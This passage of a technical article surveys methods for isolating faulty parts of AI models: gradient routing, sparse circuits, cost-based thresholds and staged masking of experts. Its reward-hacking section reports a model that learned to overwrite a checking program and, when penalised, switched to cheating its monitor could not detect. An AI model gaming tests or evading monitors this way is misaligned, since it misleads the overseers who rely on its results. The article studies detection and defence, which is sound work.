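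This can mislead an operator at two points. Before isolation, a removal test may fail to show that a head is at fault, just as it can with a redundant expert. Afterwards, anomalies may become more frequent in the backups, and the operator could end up isolating one part after another, much as mcelog retired 38 pages that probably shared a single fault. Removing the head and its backups together would work better but would also disrupt other tasks more.

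Isolating the wrong part could even make matters worse. If a head suppresses the harmful output, it will be active whenever that output appears, so a simple count of flagged tokens might wrongly identify it as the cause. Isolating that head would make the output stronger.

### Training a part to be removable

Developers can avoid some of these problems by deciding during training where a model will store a given ability. In gradient routing, introduced in 2024, they reserve some parameters for the unwanted material and let that material change only those parameters. Deleting those parameters after training should remove what the model learned from the material.

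Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed a version called selective gradient masking in *Beyond Data Filtering*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme and partner institutions. They trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and tried to make its knowledge of biology removable. In each layer, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 feedforward units for this knowledge. They treated each article according to its label.

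| Label | Parts that process the text | Parameters that change |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | All | Only the reserved ones |
| Known to be something else | All except the reserved ones | Only the others |
| Uncertain | All | All |

The second row trains the model to work without the reserved part. The third row is included because labels are never perfect. An article about medicine may contain a lot of biology, and a filter has to keep or discard the whole article. With gradient masking, unlabelled biology still tends to change mostly the reserved parameters, because the model already uses mainly those parameters for biology.

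After the researchers deleted the reserved part, the model was worse at predicting biology text than models trained without the biology articles, when compared at any given level of performance on other subjects. The method had a penalty equivalent to 5 or 6 per cent more computation. Restoring the lost knowledge took 350 steps of retraining on biology, compared with 50 for a standard method that suppresses knowledge after training.

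Leakage into the rest of the model fell as models grew. In a separate test with Spanish as the unwanted material, a model with 64 million parameters was trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After deletion, it predicted Spanish text about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, 0.7 per cent as many. But even the largest model was thousands of times smaller than DeepSeek V3, and the researchers measured only how well it predicted text, not whether it could answer questions about biology.

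This kind of removal is reversible because a developer can keep versions of the model with and without the reserved part. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, which moved knowledge of hazardous biology into removable experts, applies the same masking to whole experts.

### Removing learned cheating

Ability in a subject is fairly easy to label, but misbehaviour is harder because the monitor that labels it will miss some cases. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* with reward hacking, in which a model learns to score highly in training without doing the task properly.

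Researchers gave Qwen3-8B arithmetic puzzles and asked it to return a solution and the program that checks it. The model could cheat by replacing the checking program with one that always passes, or in two less obvious ways. A monitor could detect only the first method. When the researchers penalised the cheating it caught, the model stopped replacing the program and instead cheated on about 26 per cent of puzzles in a way the monitor could not detect.

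Their alternative, GRAFT, adds two sets of neurons to every layer, leaves the original model unchanged and penalises nothing. Flagged attempts update only the first set, while other attempts update both. The researchers also trained the model on separate programming problems with the first set switched off, so that the model would work without those neurons. During training, the model cheated openly, on up to 38 per cent of puzzles. After the researchers deleted the first set, cheating of every kind fell almost to zero, and the model solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than it had before training. Adding and deleting the same neurons without directing the updates left cheating at about 22 per cent, so directing them was essential.

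GRAFT seems to have worked here partly because the obvious way of cheating still earned full reward, so training didn't push the model toward subtler methods. This is very useful when the monitor is imperfect, but it won't always hold. Ward and colleagues note that cheating can survive if what the removable neurons learn from detected cases doesn't extend to undetected ones. Deleting those neurons can also remove useful skills, and GRAFT often did worse on the intended task than a simple penalty.

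They also fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on examples of programming work. Half of the examples involved cheating, and only a fifth of those were labelled. When a prompt told the model to cheat on 99 new tasks, it never did. Without that prompt, its advantage was unclear, because most of the models trained with other methods also cheated on less than about 5 per cent of tasks. Each method had only one training run, so small differences between them mean little.

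### Models with fewer connections

Gradient routing requires the developer to know what to isolate before training. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) took a more general approach in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, a study from OpenAI. They forced most of a model's parameters to be zero, leaving only about one in 1,000 nonzero in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has few connections, which leaves fewer ways for different computations to mix.

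The models were small and learned only Python code. For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers replaced as much of the model as they could with its average activity and kept the smallest circuit that still worked. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models of equal ability. One of them, with nine connections, selects a single or double quotation mark to close a piece of text. An early layer detects the opening mark and its type, and an attention head copies the type to the end of the text.

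Deleting a circuit severely impaired performance on the task it served, as isolation requires. It is less certain that other tasks would be unharmed, because the four main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the model and the quotation-mark task uses only nine of them. Gao and colleagues also found that some concepts in more complex tasks were still spread over several neurons that had other uses.

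A weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary one of similar ability, and the researchers don't expect such models will ever match the most capable ones. They suggest training a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with a layer-by-layer translation between the two. In an early test on a four-layer model, they changed the sparse model's representation of a quotation mark from double to single and translated that change into the ordinary model. The ordinary model then became much more likely to write a single mark. If this worked in a large model, an operator could find a circuit in the sparse model and suppress the corresponding activity in the model that people use.

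## Choosing a threshold and returning parts to service

An operator who can switch off an expert or a feature still has to decide how much evidence to wait for. Acting early removes healthy parts, while waiting gives a faulty part more time to do harm. Let p be the probability that the part will cause a serious failure if it stays in service, L the loss from that failure, and c the cost of isolating the part. Isolation is worthwhile when

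p × L > c

For example, a part with a 2 per cent chance of causing a loss of 1,000 has an expected loss of 20. Isolating it makes sense if doing so causes a loss of less than 20.

This follows a general rule in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001), which is to choose the action with the lowest expected cost, even if the problem it guards against is unlikely. For example, a bank may rationally refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate, because fraud would cost it far more than annoying a customer.

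*Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) gives Elkan's threshold as the cost of a false alarm divided by the sum of that cost and the cost of a missed failure. A false alarm here costs c. A missed failure costs L − c, because the operator would still have incurred the isolation cost c if the failure had been caught. The two costs sum to L, so the threshold is c/L, as in the rule above.

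### Why the rule suits pages better than experts

In the ByteDance replay, Linux's default rule for retiring pages had a precision of 0.35 per cent. At that precision, the rule is worthwhile only if L is more than about 286 times c. Since 286 pages hold about 1.1 MB, avoiding a crash must be worth more than 1.1 MB of memory, or about 1/230,000 of the memory on a 256 GB server.

Raising the limit doesn't necessarily make the alarms more accurate. Du and colleagues tried four limits on the same logs. The last column is 1 divided by the precision.

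| Errors in 24 hours | Precision | Recall | Minimum L, as a multiple of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.22% | 7.18% | 455 |
| 10 | 0.35% | 5.64% | 286 |
| 16 | 0.27% | 2.56% | 370 |
| 22 | 0.36% | 2.56% | 278 |

Raising the threshold from 10 errors to 22 cut recall by more than half and left precision almost unchanged. Each row has only 5 to 14 correct alarms, so the small differences in precision mean little, but there is no sign that a page with more errors is much more likely to fail.

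The harm from losing an expert varies far more than the harm from losing a page. Suppose, for illustration, that masking an ordinary expert does 1 unit of harm, and masking one of DeepSeek-R1's ten super experts does 100,000 because the model stops working. If the counter isolated experts at random, the average harm would be about 68 units, 67 of them from the super experts. At a precision of 0.35 per cent, L would have to be about 19,500 units. Exempting the ten super experts would reduce the required L to 286.

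The rule also assumes that isolation prevents the failure. If it prevents only a share e of the loss, the condition becomes

p × e × L > c

For a retired page, e is close to 1. If other parts of a model restore 60 per cent of an isolated head's effect, e is 0.4, and L must be 2.5 times as large to justify isolation.

### Turning a score into a probability

*To do or not to do* (2021) points out that a cost-based threshold requires calibrated probabilities. If a detector gives many parts a 2 per cent chance of failing, about 2 per cent of them should fail. Many detectors produce scores that rank the parts correctly but aren't probabilities in this sense.

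A common reason is that faults are much rarer in service than in the detector's training data. Elkan derives a correction for this. If the training data had equal numbers of faulty and healthy parts, and a share b of the parts in service are faulty, the corrected probability is

p′ = bp / (bp + (1 − b)(1 − p))

Suppose a detector gives a 99 per cent probability that an expert is faulty, but only one expert in 14,848 is. The corrected probability is 0.66 per cent, so L would still have to be about 150 times c.

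*Cost-Aware Prediction of Uncorrected DRAM Errors in the Field*, by Boixaderas, Zivanovic and colleagues, shows how costs affect the best threshold, using two years of logs from MareNostrum 3, a supercomputer in Barcelona. Their model scored each memory module's risk of an uncorrected error within the next day. If the score exceeded a chosen threshold, the system would save or move the running job, which they assumed would take two minutes of one machine's time.

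| Loss per failure | Best threshold | Reduction in lost computing time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 node-hours | 1.0 (never act) | none |
| 50 node-hours | 0.69 | 18% |
| 500 node-hours | 0.09 | 49% |

With a loss of 500 node-hours, the break-even probability is 1 in 15,000, far below 0.09. Much of the difference arises because the model's scores are uncalibrated. The researchers trained it on equal numbers of cases with and without an error, although cases without one were about 300 times as common. Elkan's correction for this imbalance converts a score of 0.09 to a probability of about 1 in 3,000. The rest of the gap may exist because the model could raise several alarms before a single failure, and each alarm takes two minutes.

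The model's precision was typically below 1 per cent, yet at the highest loss it saved almost half of the lost computing time. Low precision is therefore acceptable when a false alarm wastes two minutes and a failure wastes 500 hours. It would be a much bigger problem if false alarms made an AI model worse for every user.

The best threshold can also change from hour to hour. A crash in a job on 100 machines would lose 10 node-hours if the job last saved its work six minutes ago, and 500 if it last saved five hours ago. Boixaderas, Vicente and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning-based Adaptive Mitigation of Uncorrected DRAM Errors in the Field*, trained a system to weigh how much work would be lost at that moment as well as the risk of losing it. It reduced lost computing time by 54 per cent, close to what perfect foresight would have achieved. An AI operator could also weigh the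 potential damage. The same anomaly rate might justify masking an expert in a model that can delete files, but not in one that only summarises articles.

### How many healthy experts a counter would isolate

Suppose an operator copies mcelog's limit and isolates any expert with ten flags in a 24-hour window. Even a good monitor sometimes flags harmless tokens. If those flags arrive independently, the number for each expert follows a Poisson distribution. With an average of m flags, the chance of exactly k is

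P(k) = e^(−m) × m^k / k!

Adding up the chances for ten or more flags and multiplying by 14,848 gives the expected number of healthy experts isolated in each window.

| Average harmless flags per expert | Chance of ten or more | Healthy experts isolated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00001% | 0.002 |
| 2 | 0.0046% | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.11% | 16 |
| 4 | 0.81% | 121 |

Doubling the average from two to four increases the number of wrongful isolations by a factor of about 175.

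Very few mistakes are enough to reach these averages, because a simple counter would add one to the count of each of the 464 routed experts that a flagged token used. If routing is even, 64 harmless flagged tokens a day produce an average of two per expert, and 128 produce an average of four. A monitor that wrongly flags one token in a million would produce 1,000 flags per billion tokens, which would raise the average to 31 and put practically every expert over the limit.

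The operator has to divide each expert's flag count by the number of tokens it processed. Suppose two experts each have ten flags in a window, but one processed a million tokens and the other 100,000. If the monitor wrongly flags ten tokens per million on average, the first expert should have about ten false flags and would reach ten in more than half of all windows. The second should have about one, so its ten flags are suspicious, because it would reach that many by chance only about once in nine million windows.

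With an expected count for each expert, the operator can choose a limit that makes false alarms as rare as necessary. If each healthy expert averages two flags a day, a limit of ten isolates about 250 healthy experts a year, while a limit of 13 isolates about one. The higher limit also slows detection. A faulty expert that averages eight flags a day reaches ten on 28 per cent of days but 13 on only 6 per cent, so the typical wait before it is isolated grows from three or four days to about 16.

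Statisticians study this trade-off between speed and false alarms as "quickest change detection". *A Mixture-of-Experts Framework for Multi-Stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) proposes combining several detection methods (the "experts") in a weighted sum and raising an alarm when the sum exceeds a threshold. An operator might combine flag counts with changes in routing load this way.

Rates can mislead when an expert has little traffic, because a single flag in 100 tokens is a rate of 10,000 per million. Envoy, a program that distributes requests among servers, avoids this problem by requiring a minimum amount of traffic. According to Envoy's *Outlier detection (proto)*, it by default compares success rates only if at least five servers have each handled 100 requests within ten seconds. It then removes servers whose success rate is more than 1.9 standard deviations below the average.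 That cutoff may suit a small group of servers, but if the rates of 14,848 healthy experts followed a normal distribution, about 430 would be that far below average.

### Bursts, shared causes and attacks

The Poisson calculation assumes that one harmless flag doesn't make another more likely. But if a monitor misreads a passage, it may flag several neighbouring tokens, and the router may have sent them all to the same expert. Suppose flags always come in groups of five. An average of two flags per window is then 0.4 groups, and two groups reach the limit of ten. The chance of at least two groups is about 6.2 per cent, so the counter would isolate about 914 healthy experts instead of 0.7.

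Counting at most one flag per conversation would remove much of this effect, but the limit would also have to be lower. On MareNostrum 3, Boixaderas and colleagues counted only the first uncorrected error on a machine within a week, because the operators took the machine out of service after that error. This reduced the total from 333 to 67 and the number caused by overheating from 262 to 12.

A cause that affects every expert is harder to handle. If a bug in the serving software increased harmless flags twentyfold, the average would rise from two to 40 and almost every expert would exceed the limit. Dividing flags by tokens processed wouldn't help, because the number of tokens would stay the same. Comparing each expert with the others over the same period would show that the problem wasn't specific to one of them.

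If every server appears unhealthy, Route 53, the Amazon Web Services product that directs users to servers, treats them all as healthy, because the health check itself may be wrong. A model operator could have a similar rule that suspends automatic isolation and alerts an engineer when many experts exceed their limits at once.

Attackers can also be a shared cause of false flags, which they can trigger deliberately, and every user then loses the isolated experts. With a limit of ten flags, one person might need only a few requests to isolate an expert. Counting at most one flag per account would make this harder, but an attacker can open many accounts.

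An attacker could instead slowly raise an expert's normal rate so that later anomalies no longer stand out. *TrackShield* (2026), a defence for software that tracks objects in video, excludes frames with high anomaly scores from its record of normal behaviour. An operator could likewise exclude suspicious traffic when estimating the expert's normal rate, though an attacker who stayed just below the threshold would still have some influence on the estimate.

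### Isolating an expert in stages

*TrackShield* uses a weaker response for an emerging anomaly and a stronger one when enough recent frames have been anomalous. An operator could treat an expert in a similar way:

1. Test the model without the expert. The operator masks it in a separate copy, replays the flagged prompts and repeats the usual tests.
2. Reduce the expert's use. The operator lowers its router score, so that it receives less weight and fewer tokens.
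3. Mask the expert for some users, for example in a random 10 per cent of conversations.
4. Mask the expert for everyone, after an engineer has reviewed the evidence.

The first step is to estimate e from the flagged prompts and c from the ordinary tests, before any user is affected. The tests should include written answers and refusals of harmful requests.

The second step can be gentle. In the earlier example with four experts, A had a score of 2.20 and a weight of 0.6. Lowering the score by 0.7 reduces A's weight to 0.43. Lowering it by 1.0 puts A in third place, so the router picks B and C. On a token where A is far ahead of the others, the router would still pick A. This preserves A's most specialised work, but may also preserve the harmful behaviour. Envoy has a comparable "degraded" status for servers. Degraded servers receive requests only when there aren't enough healthy ones.

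The third step is a proper experiment. If flags fall from ten per million tokens to two where the expert is masked, but stay at ten elsewhere, masking it probably works. If flags increase where it is masked, the expert was probably suppressing the bad output. Envoy also lets administrators set the percentage of detected servers that it removes. For one detection method the default is zero, so administrators can see which servers Envoy would remove before letting it act.

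A cap on how many parts can be removed limits the damage if the isolation system goes wrong. By default, Envoy removes at most 10 per cent of a group of servers. The same cap would let an operator mask nearly 1,500 of DeepSeek V3's experts, which is far too many. In tests by Li and colleagues, losing 1/8 of the experts made the model noticeably worse at mathematics, while losing 1/32 made little difference. One or two experts per layer would be a more cautious limit, with super experts exempt from masking.

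Human review slows the process, but the operator can block flagged outputs in the meantime. An engineer may recognise a cause that the counter doesn't record, such as a software update an hour before the flags began.

### Returning a part to service

Envoy's *Outlier detection* describes a way to return servers to use. The first removal lasts 30 seconds, the second in a row 60 seconds, and so on up to five minutes. Once the server is healthy again, the length of its next removal gradually decreases. This works because many server problems, such as overload, go away without a repair.

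Quarantine doesn't change an expert's parameters, so an expert won't recover just by being out of service. After a serving fault, the operator should return it only once engineers have fixed the software, and after an attack, only once the operator has blocked the requests. If the fault is in the expert's own parameters, the operator has to retrain or replace it first.

Before returning a part to service, the operator should test it under conditions that resemble real use. Envoy's documentation warns that a server can return too early if its health check doesn't test the path that real requests take. By default, a single successful check may be enough to return it. Similarly, an expert could pass a general knowledge test and still misbehave when a particular trigger appears, so the operator should test it on the flagged prompts and on new ones like them.

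Isolation also makes it harder to find out whether the alarm was right. MareNostrum's administrators retired 51 memory modules because of early warnings, and most of those modules had no earlier errors in the log. Since the modules were no longer in use, Boixaderas and colleagues couldn't tell whether any would have failed. They recommend monitoring retired modules for a while on backup machines.

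Retesting a quarantined part is easier with a model than with hardware, because a copy of an expert is identical to the original. The operator can run a second copy of the model with the expert active, give it a sample of real requests, and discard its answers. If that copy still produces more flags than the masked version, the quarantine remains justified. If both produce flags at the same rate, either the traffic has changed or the expert was never responsible.

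A part can return to service through the same stages in reverse, starting with a small share of conversations. Sun and colleagues let a repaired GPU load its software and experts separately, then add it between two processing steps. An operator could unmask an expert at a similar point, but preferably only for new conversations, because unmasking it partway through a conversation would mix calculations from two versions of the model.

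### Rolling back, filtering or retraining instead

Isolation competes with measures that don't require the operator to find the faulty part.

| Measure | Time to take effect | What users lose | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block flagged outputs | Almost none | Some harmless answers | Misses whatever the monitor misses |
| Return to an earlier model | Minutes, if it is ready | Every improvement since then | The earlier model may have the same fault |
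| Mask an expert | Almost none | Some ability, often hard to predict | The behaviour may continue without the expert |
| Retrain the model | Often days or longer | Little, if it goes well | Needs suitable examples and new tests |

Blocking outputs affects fewer answers than masking an expert. With even routing, almost every 100-token answer uses any given expert, so masking one could slightly change nearly all answers. A filter that wrongly blocks 0.5 per cent of harmless answers leaves the other 99.5 per cent unchanged.

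But masking can also prevent harm that the monitor doesn't detect. Suppose a model would produce 1,000 harmful answers, the monitor detects 60 per cent of them, and one expert causes 90 per cent of all 1,000. Blocking flagged answers leaves 400. Masking the expert leaves 100, if no other part starts producing them instead. Using both leaves 40, if the monitor works equally well on the remaining answers. This is the best argument for isolation, but it depends on the fault being concentrated in one place.

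Rolling back has the advantage of restoring a model that the developer has already tested as a whole. It is the obvious choice when the trouble began with an update. In Li and colleagues' system, restarting DeepSeek V3 took 83 seconds with a stored copy of the compiled program, but 12.9 minutes when the program had to be compiled from scratch. An operator who wants to roll back quickly should therefore keep the earlier model compiled and ready to load.

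Retraining is the only one of these measures that can correct the fault while keeping the rest of the model up to date. It can also introduce new faults, so the operator has to retest the whole model. The other measures can reduce the harm in the meantime.

### Existing systems that come close

No published system appears to count anomalies for each expert or circuit and isolate the worst ones automatically. A company could be using one that it hasn't described publicly.

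ReviveMoE comes closest because it masks experts without human help, but it does so in response to failed chips. It checks whether each program still sends a regular signal, and it reads fault codes whose six severity levels range from harmless to requiring complete isolation of the chip. Sun and colleagues' system also handles only parts that stop responding and explicitly excludes silent data corruption.

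*Energy-efficient operation of neural operators for virtual sensing* (2026) describes a system that quarantines a whole neural operator, a network that approximates the solutions of physical equations. When the researchers altered a model's parameters, a guard detected the change before the next request and blocked the model from running. The service stayed in quarantine until a replacement had passed its tests. With only periodic checks, the altered model answered 16 requests, all incorrectly, before a check detected the change. The researchers ran each test once per model. The guard detects changes to parameters, so it wouldn't find a fault present from the start.

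Other systems respond to hardware faults inside a network. *EPSILON* (2025) records the normal statistics of a fault-free network and sets a separate detection threshold for each layer, since errors in early layers tend to spread. *A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals* (2026) repairs the effects of faults while the network runs. This repair reduced the extra error from faults by an average of 23.4 per cent. Both systems use the fault-free network to define what is normal, so a harmful behaviour learned in training would count as normal too.

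*From Sensors to Silicon* (2026) cites a survey by Guven and colleagues that lists what a self-healing chip needs: sensors that monitor its health, a method of diagnosis, a way to decide what to do, and circuits that can bypass the faulty region. Even in hardware, systems that combine all four are still uncommon, and the survey concludes that fully autonomous self-healing remains immature.
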